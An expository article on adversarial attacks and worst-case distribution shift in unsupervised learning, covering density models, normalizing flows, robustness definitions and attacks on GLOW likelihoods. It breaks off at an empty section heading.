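# Adversarial attacks and worst-case distribution shift in unsupervised learning: do robustness results for classifiers carry over?

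## Background: models without labels, and what is known about robust classifiers

In unsupervised learning, a model learns from examples without labels. A supervised image classifier trains on photographs paired with the right answer, such as "cat" or "truck", while an unsupervised model receives only the photographs. Many unsupervised models estimate the probability distribution that the photographs came from. People use this estimate to generate new examples, compress data, or flag inputs unlike anything in the training set.

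In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, usually very slightly, to make a model's output as wrong as possible. Under distribution shift, the data a model receives in use follow a different distribution from the training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Research on both has concentrated on classifiers. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that much less work dealt with unsupervised learning. In *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Mohus and Li (2023) searched the literature systematically and found 86 relevant papers, mostly on privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data.

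Robustness results for classifiers do not necessarily carry over to unsupervised learning. Slightly altering the pixels in a photograph of a cat leaves the correct label unchanged, but it generally changes the true probability density, which is the value a density model should output.

### Densities and how to score them

A density estimator is a model that assigns a probability density q(x) to any input x. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so its value at a single point can exceed 1. The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the observed examples the highest joint density. For independent examples, the joint density is the product of their individual densities, so maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log q(x) over the examples. Each term in the sum is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log loss,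 of one example. A low NLL means that the model assigns the input a high density.

Suppose that a thermometer's errors follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An engineer who does not know this records errors of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.9. She fits a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean m. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an error x is then 0.919 + (x − m)²/2, where 0.919 is half the logarithm of 2π. The total NLL of her three errors is smallest when m is their average, 1. Under her fitted model, N(1, 1), an error of 1 has an NLL of 0.919 and an error of −2 has an NLL of 5.419.

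Her model's average NLL is 1.16 on the three training values but 1.92 on fresh errors from the true distribution. Not all of that 1.92 is her fault. The entropy of a distribution P is the expected NLL under P's own density p:

H(P) = E_P[−log p(x)]

For N(0, 1) it equals 1.42, and no model can do better on average. The remaining 0.50 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution P to the model Q:

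KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log p(x) − log q(x)]

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Expected log loss equals entropy plus KL divergence, which in this context is also called regret. Unlike an error rate, which cannot exceed 100%, log loss has no upper limit. If the model gives zero density to a region where real data fall, the KL divergence is infinite.

Papers on image models usually report NLL in bits per dimension, using base-2 logarithms and dividing by the number of input coordinates. The thermometer has one coordinate, so its NLL of 1.92 becomes 2.77 bits per dimension. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension between two such pictures adds up to 307 bits, so the model assigns one of them about 2³⁰⁷ times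 the density of the other.

### How the main model families represent a distribution

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, made of neural-network layers, that carries the data onto a simple distribution such as the standard normal. With n for the normal density and J(x) for the matrix of partial derivatives of f, the change-of-variables rule gives

log q(x) = log n(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

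The determinant corrects for stretching. For example, where f doubles lengths in one dimension, the density at x is twice the normal density at f(x). The engineer's model is a very simple flow, f(x) = x − 1, with determinant 1. Designers use only layers whose determinants are easy to compute, which makes it practical to compute the exact likelihood. To generate an example, one draws a normal sample and applies the inverse of f.

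Variational autoencoders (VAEs) grew out of the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. As Mohus and Li describe it, a VAE constrains the codes so that random noise fed to the decoder produces outputs statistically similar to the training set. The density of x is an average of the decoder's density q(x|z) over all possible codes z, which is too expensive to compute. Training instead raises a lower bound. The encoder proposes a distribution r(z|x) over codes that could have produced x, and

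log q(x) ≥ E_r[log q(x|z)] − KL(r(z|x) ‖ n(z))

The expectation is higher when reconstruction is better, while the KL term keeps the codes close to the noise distribution n. A VAE gives only a bound on the likelihood, so a bad score can come from a poor encoder as well as from a low density.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator, which turns random noise into examples, against a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell those examples from real training data. The generator defines a distribution only implicitly. We can draw samples from it but have no practical way to compute the density of a given input, so attacks on a model's likelihood do not apply to standard GANs.

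An autoregressive model splits an input into a sequence and predicts each element from the elements before it, so q(x) is the product of the terms q(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}). Large language models do this with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the three tokens of a short text get probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the NLL of the text is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. The likelihood is exact, and because text is discrete, it is a probability rather than a density, so the NLL cannot be negative.

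Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a forward process shrinks each training example and adds Gaussian noise until only noise remains. With a constant noise rate, an example x₀ noised until time t follows a normal distribution with mean e^(−t/2)·x₀ and variance 1 − e^(−t) in each coordinate. A neural network learns the score of the noised data at every time, which is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. For N(0, 1), the score at x is −x, which points towards where the data are dense. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and follows the learned score backwards in time over several hundred steps, adding a little fresh noise at each step.

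The network in a diffusion model outputs gradients, so the likelihood has to be computed separately. One method computes a lower bound on it, as a VAE does. The other replaces the random backward process with a deterministic differential equation that has the same distribution at every time if the score is exact. Solving this equation gives an invertible map, in effect a normalizing flow, and integrating numerically along it gives a density.

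### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines an attack on a classifier as a search for a small, harmful perturbation. Given an input x with correct class c*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, such that the classifier's most probable class at x + δ is no longer c*. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. The most common choice on CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length.

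A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 0.96, though each pixel changes by only about 3% of its range. The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then shifts each input coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. When Rios Insua and colleagues used it on a simple network that classified 99% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, accuracy fell to 62%.

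Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger, repeated form. The attacker takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget if it is outside, and repeats. Under the ℓ∞ norm, moving back means clipping each coordinate.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so published figures give the share of inputs on which particular attacks failed. These figures are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack lowers them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists one classifier with 46.5% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

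Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. In place of the ordinary loss ℓ, the learner minimises the loss at the worst perturbation of each training example (x, y):

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD approximates the inner maximum, and then an ordinary gradient step updates the model's parameters θ at the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for continuously differentiable losses if the inner search has found a true maximiser, which it may not have for deep networks. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) note that the inner problem is generally non-concave and prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard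 for networks with the common piecewise-linear ReLU units.

The most robust classifiers reported here still misclassify about one CIFAR-10 test image in four under attack, although the task is easy and has only ten classes. An ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 0%. In late 2020 the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed the model of Madry and colleagues at 44.04%. By July 2026 the top RobustBench entry had 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the top model reached 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy with half the perturbation budget. The newest model on that leaderboard dates from 2024, but the one later result included here is similar. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small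 Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or the closest available architecture. For models designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the other two barely change.

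Larger training sets and models have improved robustness more slowly. In tests of 36 vision models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in training data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size cut it by 13.4%. The tests used black-box attacks such as masks, random perturbations and image corruptions, so the figures are not directly comparable with AutoAttack scores.

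Researchers still disagree about why the weakness persists. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account, based on the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, that set had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of the class. A region that extends across nearly all dimensions of image space passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the region. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as this dimension fell, which is consistent with the account but doesn't prove the cause.

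Even a classifier that resists every change within the norm budget may place its decision boundaries where people would not. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On images made to set it against another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance, whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The norm budget stands in for the set of changes that preserve the correct class, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of each natural image.

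### Distributionally robust optimisation

Adversarial training protects single inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) protects against a change in the whole distribution. It chooses the model whose worst expected loss over a set 𝒫 of distributions is smallest:

minimise over θ: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

Z is a data point, with its label if it has one. The set 𝒫, known as the ambiguity set, is usually a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution P₀, and the choice of distance determines which distributions it contains.

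The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. A transport plan M is a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows P₀. W1 charges the distance moved, and W2 charges its square and then takes the root:

W1(P, P₀) = min over M of E_M‖Z − Z′‖

W2(P, P₀) = ( min over M of E_M‖Z − Z′‖² )^(1/2)

The Wasserstein ball is the set of all P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

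An f-divergence compares the two densities as a ratio. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(P‖P₀) = E_P₀[ f( p(Z)/p₀(Z) ) ]

and the ball is the set of all P with D_f(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

KL and Wasserstein balls contain very different distributions. For example, a training set might have 90 readings at 0 and 10 at 5. Raising the share of fives from 10% to 30% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a W1 distance of 1.0, because a fifth of the mass has to move five units. Shifting every reading up by 0.1 gives a W1 distance of just 0.1 but an infinite KL divergence, because the training set has no readings at 0.1 or 5.1. In a KL ball, an adversary can only reweight the existing data, while a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with different support, as Sinha and colleagues stress.

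A Wasserstein ball also differs from the perturbation limit in adversarial training, because it limits the average movement across all points rather than the movement of each point. With a W1 radius of 0.1, the adversary could move one of the hundred readings by ten units if it left the others unchanged.

For classifiers, Sinha and colleagues usually set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so the adversary can change the input but not its label. An unlabelled data point has no label to hold fixed, so the adversary can change all of it.

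### The classifier findings in question

Five findings about classifiers are candidates for transfer to models trained without labels.

1. Small perturbations defeat ordinary models.
2. Adversarial training restores much of the lost accuracy, at a cost on clean inputs.
3. Wasserstein DRO gives certificates, meaning computable upper bounds on the worst loss over the ball, when the loss is smooth enough in the input.
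4. DRO by reweighting targets the subpopulations on which a model does badly.
5. Extra unlabelled data improves robustness: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and beat the best robust accuracy of the time by over 5 points.

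## What counts as an adversarial attack when there is no label

Small perturbations cause ordinary classifiers to make errors, but it is less clear what would count as a successful attack on a density estimator. Attacks on classifiers assume that the true class is the same throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, so any change in the model's output is an error. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) includes this assumption in its definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the original class still be the most probable one at the perturbed input under the true distribution. The true density, however, generally varies within the ball, so a density model that gave every point in it the same value would be wrong.

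Even for classifiers, the choice of definition matters once the premise fails. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions. Write h(x) for the class that the model outputs, c(x) for the true class, and x′ for the perturbed input. An attack succeeds

- under prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- under corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x)
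- under error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The definitions coincide if the model is right at x and the true class is constant nearby. Otherwise they can give very different values for robustness. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits. The true class is 1 whenever the first bit is 1, but the model outputs 1 only if the first 20 bits are all 1. An attacker needs about ten bit flips on average to change the model's output, so the model looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. Yet without any attack it is wrong on almost half of all inputs, and flipping the first bit makes it wrong on nearly all the others. For rules of this kind, Diochnos and colleagues prove that error-region robustness is at most one flip more than the length of the shorter rule. Under the other two definitions, robustness keeps growing with the length of the model's rule.

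A classifier that is right everywhere has no adversarial risk under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues point out that its risk can still be high under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because the true class may change close to an input. For classifiers this happens only near the boundary between classes, whereas the value of a density changes almost everywhere.

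### Four notions of vulnerability

Let q be the model's density, p the true density and ε the perturbation budget. Raw sensitivity is the largest change in the model's log-density within the budget:

R(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |log q(x + δ) − log q(x)|

This corresponds to prediction change, since it compares the model only with itself. Excess sensitivity corresponds to the error region. It subtracts the change in the true log-density before taking the maximum:

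X(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |[log q(x + δ) − log q(x)] − [log p(x + δ) − log p(x)]|

If e(x) = log q(x) − log p(x) is the model's error at x, then the excess sensitivity X(x) is the largest change in that error within the ball. A model whose density is too low by the same factor throughout the ball has an error there but no excess sensitivity. Regret is the average of −e(x) over real data, so a model can have low regret and still have high excess sensitivity near inputs that rarely occur in real data but that an attacker can choose.

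A decision failure occurs when a perturbation moves an input across a detector's threshold. A density-based anomaly detector flags an input when log q(x) falls below a threshold t, which engineers often set so that a fixed share of ordinary data, such as 95%, passes. A likelihood-lowering attack triggers a false alarm on an ordinary input, and a likelihood-raising attack lets an anomaly through.

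In a semantic failure, the score changes by more than some tolerance even though people see the same thing in both inputs. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) defines adversarial perturbations for classifiers in a similar way, requiring that a reference classifier, such as human vision, put both inputs in the same class. People can serve as the reference for content, such as whether two photographs show the same cat, but not for density, because they cannot tell how probable a photograph is.

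### Attacking a model that is exactly right

Suppose that the data follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and that the model is exactly right, so q = p. Then

log q(x) = −91.9 − ‖x‖²/2

The squared distance ‖x‖² averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so a typical point lies about 10 from the mean. Pushing such a point outward by 1 lowers its log-density by (11² − 10²)/2 = 10.5 nats, which divides the density by about 36,000, though each coordinate grows by only 10%. If the coordinates were brightness values measured from mid-grey, the push would slightly increase contrast. A push of the same length in a random direction typically changes the log-density by about 1 nat.

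Sensitivity is even higher in directions where the data hardly vary. Suppose one direction has variance 0.01 instead of 1. Moving a distance of 1 from the mean along that direction lowers the log-density by 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 nats, compared with half a nat along any other axis. A correct density must fall this steeply because the move covers ten standard deviations. Photographs have many such low-variance directions, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. An accurate density model of photographs must therefore be very sensitive to some kinds of pixel noise.

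Both pushes reveal a serious vulnerability when measured by raw sensitivity, but none when measured by excess sensitivity, because the model is exact. In the standard normal case, a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary data flags points more than 11.15 from the mean. An attacker who pushes every input outward by 1 gets all points that started beyond 10.15 flagged, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 40%. No improvement in density estimation could prevent this. Whether the model also fails semantically depends on what the data represent. If the push is a small change in contrast, people would see the same picture, so even an exact model would fail semantically.

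By comparison, a normal distribution with the right mean and 100 times the true variance in every direction is badly wrong but much flatter.

| | Exact model | Model with 100 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 181 nats |
| Raw sensitivity at distance 10 | 10.5 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Excess sensitivity at distance 10 | 0 | 10.4 nats |
| False alarms without and with the attack | 5% and 40% | 5% and 40% |

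The flat model looks a hundred times more robust when measured by raw sensitivity, but it is a much worse model and its decisions are no safer. Its density still falls with distance from the mean, so a threshold reset to pass 95% of ordinary data flags exactly the same points as before.

Classifiers can have a version of this problem when the norm ball includes inputs of another class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that, on MNIST, defences against norm-bounded perturbations make classifiers ignore real changes in an image's content. Its attack changes the meaning of an image without changing the classifier's output, and can reduce the true accuracy of adversarially trained and certified models to that of random guessing.

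### Anomaly thresholds depend on the coordinates

Low density may not be the right criterion for an anomaly. In the 100-dimensional example, the density is highest at the mean, so a density threshold treats the mean as the most ordinary point, yet practically no sample falls near it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) discusses an alternative, the typicality test. Applied to a single input x, it accepts x if the NLL is close to the entropy of the distribution. Here the entropy is 141.9 nats, and the NLL of ordinary points varies around it with a standard deviation of about 7. The NLL at the mean is 91.9, so the test rejects the mean. To get an anomaly past this test, an attacker has to bring its density into a band, because the test also flags densities that are too high.

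Le Lan and Dinh prove that both rules depend on the choice of coordinates, even with a perfect density model. Under the change-of-variables rule, changing coordinates divides the density at each point by the local stretching factor. For example, a standard normal variable has density 0.40 at 0 and 0.05 at 2. Mapping each value to its cumulative probability moves these two points to 0.50 and 0.98 and makes the variable uniform. Every point then has density 1, so neither the threshold nor the typicality test can tell them apart. The same construction works in many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to build coordinates that give each point an arbitrary density, which can reverse the original ranking.

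Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and model capacity, whether a point is judged anomalous should not depend on any continuous invertible change of representation. Pixel coordinates are arguably not arbitrary, since researchers state perturbation budgets in pixel values because these roughly track what people can see. But this is prior knowledge about the task, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such knowledge an explicit part of the anomaly detector.

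Raw sensitivity also depends on the coordinates. For the exact model, it drops to zero in coordinates that make the data uniform. The error log q(x) − log p(x) stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Excess sensitivity therefore depends on the coordinates only through the shape of the perturbation ball, which is a good reason to prefer it as a definition.

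### What an evaluator can measure

Nobody can compute excess sensitivity on real data, because the true density is unknown. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes a similar problem for classifiers: error-region risk is typically not measurable, since perturbed points usually come without labels. The problem is milder for classifiers because a person could in principle label a perturbed photograph by looking at it, but could not determine its density that way.

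A small perturbation can change the true density substantially. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019), which deals with classifiers, requires perturbations that preserve density and states that small ones should do so if the density is smooth enough. The standard normal density in 100 dimensions is not smooth enough for this to hold for perturbations of length 1.

On synthetic data, the evaluator knows p and can compute the excess for any perturbation. But how a model behaves on simple synthetic data may be weak evidence of how it behaves on photographs.

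Comparing two models gives partial information about their errors on real data. Suppose the same perturbation lowers one model's log-density by 40 nats and another's by 10. The unknown change in log p is the same for both, so their errors in estimating it differ by 30 nats. At least one model therefore has an excess sensitivity of 15 nats or more, though the comparison does not show which. Agreement between two models is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since models with similar designs may share the same error.

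Measuring raw sensitivity requires only the model, and the result is easier to interpret alongside the spread of scores on ordinary test data and the effect of a random perturbation of equal length. In the Gaussian example, the 10.5 nats amount to 1.5 standard deviations of the ordinary scores and about ten times the effect of a random perturbation. An evaluator can also count threshold crossings and ask people whether the content of an input has changed. As with classifiers, the result of any particular attack is only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

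### An attack based on dissimilar inputs

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, avoid the true density by reversing the classifier definition. A classifier attack searches for a similar input with a different output. Theirs searches for an input as dissimilar as possible from x on which the model's loss is no greater than on x. For an autoencoder that reconstructs x as Φ(x), the condition is

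‖x − Φ(x + δ)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − Φ(x)‖₂

Both sides measure the distance to the original x. If the autoencoder reconstructs x with an error of 0.05, the attacker may change x drastically, as long as the reconstruction of the changed input is within 0.05 of x.

Hsu and colleagues measure similarity by mutual information, I(X, Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Mutual information is a property of random variables, but x and x + δ are two fixed vectors, so the method first has to create a sample of pairs from them. One way is to multiply both vectors by each of several hundred random matrices. The other takes the outputs of each filter in the network's first convolutional layer. A small neural network T then learns to give high values to matching pairs and low values to shuffled ones. The estimate is the largest value it reaches of

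E_matched[T] − log E_shuffled[exp(T)]

which is a lower bound on the mutual information of the constructed pairs. The attack alternates between two updates. One moves δ to reduce the estimate and, if the loss condition fails, to repair it. The other adjusts the weight on the loss condition, which tends to grow while the condition fails. After each step, the method clips the input to the valid pixel range. Hsu and colleagues suggest imposing no further limit on the size of δ.

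The similarity measure depends on how the pairs are made. In a test on CIFAR-10, the average estimate rose from 1.35 with 50 random projections to 2.32 with 500, then levelled off.

It is doubtful whether meeting the condition should count as a failure of the model. An autoencoder that removed every perturbation, so that Φ(x + δ) = Φ(x), would satisfy it for every δ, and removing perturbations is the purpose of a denoising autoencoder. Hsu and colleagues connect these examples with generalisation errors and use them mainly as extra training data. Retraining a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to use few active code units, with these examples cut its test error by 56.7% on MNIST and by 73.5% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. However, adding faint Gaussian noise to the training data cut the same errors by 50.1% and 66.1%, so most of the gain did not require adversarial examples.

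Other models gave mixed results. An adversarial autoencoder on MNIST improved by 4.3% with the new examples, while Gaussian noise made it at least 15% worse. In a separate test, an autoencoder that selects informative features improved its reconstruction on five of six datasets, but its error nearly doubled on the sixth, Coil-20, a small set of object photographs. The attack had succeeded on only 9% of that dataset's training images, and Hsu and colleagues attribute the higher error to limits of the feature-selection procedure and the model's capacity.

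### Threats by target and access

An attacker can interfere with an unsupervised model at several points.

| Target | What the attacker changes | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|
| Density value | An input during use | Hide an anomaly or trigger a false alarm |
| Encoding | An input during use | Produce a different code, reconstruction or cluster |
| Generated sample | The noise or code fed to a generator | Produce a poor or unintended sample |
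| Training data | Examples before or during training | Distort the fitted distribution or plant a hidden trigger |

Rios Insua and colleagues give an example of the first row from fraud detection, in which fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction is likely to attract attention make several smaller ones instead. Standard quality scores can miss attacks on generated samples. Mohus and Li cite work in which the Fréchet Inception Distance and the Inception Score, two common measures of generated images, failed to reveal adversarial examples. Protecting training data against one kind of corruption can weaken protection against another. *On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018) identifies a trade-off between resisting adversarial changes and resisting outliers in estimates of location and scale.

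The attacker's access matters as much as the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can follow the gradient of log q. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be numerical scores or just a flag. Rios Insua and colleagues consider white-box access rare except for insiders, and describe partial knowledge, or grey-box access, as the most common case in security. Limiting access isn't always a strong defence, because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full knowledge, and try the result on the real target. No attacker knows the true density, so even a white-box attacker cannot maximise excess sensitivity directly.

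Mohus and Li's systematic review covers 86 papers on these threats, found in searches that ended in August 2022. Of these, 42 dealt with GANs, 25 with autoencoders, ten with clustering and three with super-resolution, which enlarges low-resolution images. Fourteen papers, most of which also belong to one of these groups, involved classifiers supported by unsupervised learning, but only four of the fourteen examined the classifier's own robustness. Most of the GAN papers concerned privacy, and only 10% studied adversarial examples, compared with 60% of the autoencoder papers. Six of the ten clustering papers studied poisoning, in which the attack comes through the training data. Across the targets, attackers generally did better when they knew more about the system.

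The review has no category for flows, diffusion models or density estimators. Its search terms covered clustering, autoencoders, GANs and unsupervised learning in general, so the search could easily have missed work on likelihoods. The omission is therefore weak evidence about how much of that work existed.

Defences received less attention than attacks, except for differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a single training example. Two defences developed for classifiers, fine-pruning and activation clustering, did not work against poisoning of generative models in the studies that Mohus and Li reviewed. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean inputs, and activation clustering is meant to detect poisoned inputs from the values of a hidden layer. Adversarial training made autoencoders more robust to the attack used in training, but some studies found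 that it reduced performance on clean inputs, and one found that it did not generalise to other perturbations.

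## Attacks on likelihood scores

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on classifiers, also works on density estimators. The attacker puts the negative log-likelihood (NLL) in place of the classification loss and follows its gradient with respect to the input. Going up the gradient gives a likelihood-lowering attack, and going down it gives a likelihood-raising attack:

lower the likelihood: x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇NLL(x)) )

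raise the likelihood: x ← clip( x − α · sign(∇NLL(x)) )

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps the result within the budget and the valid pixel range.

Computing the gradient requires no labels, but choosing whether to raise or lower the score requires knowing which inputs are anomalies. *RODEO* (2025) gives the general rule for outlier detectors, which is to raise the outlier score of ordinary inputs and lower it for anomalies. An attack on a classifier succeeds once the predicted class changes, but this attack has no natural end point because the NLL can rise without limit. Two reference values help in interpreting the results: the NLL after adding random noise of the same size, and 8 bits per dimension, which any image would score under a model that considered all 256 brightness levels equally likely.

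### Results on normalizing flows

In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) attacked two flows, GLOW and the older RealNVP. Both rely on coupling layers, which copy half of the coordinates and feed them to a neural network whose outputs determine how the layer scales and shifts the other half. Pope and colleagues limited perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm and measured them in brightness levels, so ε = 8 is the usual budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They attacked GLOW with 32 PGD steps on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and with 40 steps on 1,200 photographs from LSUN Bedroom.

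The table compares three versions of GLOW by their average NLL under attack, in bits per dimension. The ordinary version was trained on clean images, the adversarially trained version only on images perturbed by ten steps of PGD with ε = 8, and the hybrid version on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images.

| ε | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, hybrid | LSUN, ordinary | LSUN, adversarial | LSUN, hybrid |
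|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

A change of two brightness steps, less than 1% of the range, raises the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's average to 14 bits, much worse than the 8 bits of a model that has learned nothing about images. Pope and colleagues also tried larger perturbations on LSUN, where the ordinary model's average levelled off at about 36 for ε = 16 and ε = 32. At ε = 32, the adversarially trained model reached 7.7 and the hybrid model 8.1. RealNVP was also fragile. With ε = 8, fifty PGD steps raised its average from 2.9 to 24.9 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and from 2.7 to 19.8 on LSUN. Random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8 and 4.8. The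 averages were still climbing between 20 and 50 steps, so the true worst case is probably higher.

The figure of 2.0 million is unreliable. Pope and colleagues report that GLOW's scores on CIFAR-10 varied between evaluations at ε = 8 and above, with values as high as 10¹⁶, but hardly varied at smaller ε. The average is also a poor guide to the score of a typical image, because a single image scoring 20 billion would be enough to produce it. The score of their example image, a frog, rose from 1.6 to 150.

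GLOW's design is a plausible explanation for such extremes. Its many successive coupling layers multiply by the exponential of a network output, so a small change can grow enormously through the flow. If the NLL comes almost entirely from the normal density at the end, 320 bits per dimension means that the transformed coordinates are about 21 in size, while typical values under that density are about 1. Maximum likelihood also encourages some of this growth. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that the determinant term in a flow's likelihood encourages sensitivity to input changes, whereas researchers have long used penalties to reduce it in classifiers and autoencoders.

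### How much of the change is model error

The table measures raw rather than excess sensitivity, since the true density of photographs should also fall when someone adds pixel noise. That fall has a rough limit. Suppose one picture in a million is an ordinary picture with independent noise that shifts each coordinate by −4 to 4 steps, with all nine shifts equally likely. Each pattern of shifts then has probability 9⁻³⁰⁷², or log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits per dimension. The rarity of noisy pictures adds 20 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per dimension. A perturbation of up to four steps can therefore raise the true NLL by at most about 3.2 bits per dimension, whereas the ordinary GLOW model's NLL rose by about 317.

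The limit hardly depends on how common the noise is. If only one picture in 10¹⁰⁰ had it, the limit would rise by 0.1 bits per dimension. For ε = 1, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.6 bits per dimension, while GLOW's NLL rose by 2.9. Excess sensitivity therefore accounts for at least 1.3 bits per dimension of that rise, or about 4,000 bits per picture. Small perturbations cause ordinary flows to fail as well as ordinary classifiers, even under a definition that allows the correct answer to change.

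The hybrid model's NLL rose by 1.1 at ε = 1 and by 1.7 at ε = 4, both within these limits. Its response could be accurate, but a model whose density is too flat would also stay within the limits.

Pope and colleagues did not set a detection threshold, so their averages do not give a rate of decision failures. The undefended models' score shifts are so large that they would almost certainly trigger many false alarms. For the defended models, the outcome depends on how widely the scores of unperturbed photographs vary. On semantic failure, Pope and colleagues say the perturbed photographs still look normal to the human eye, and their example images support this.

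### Why hybrid training works

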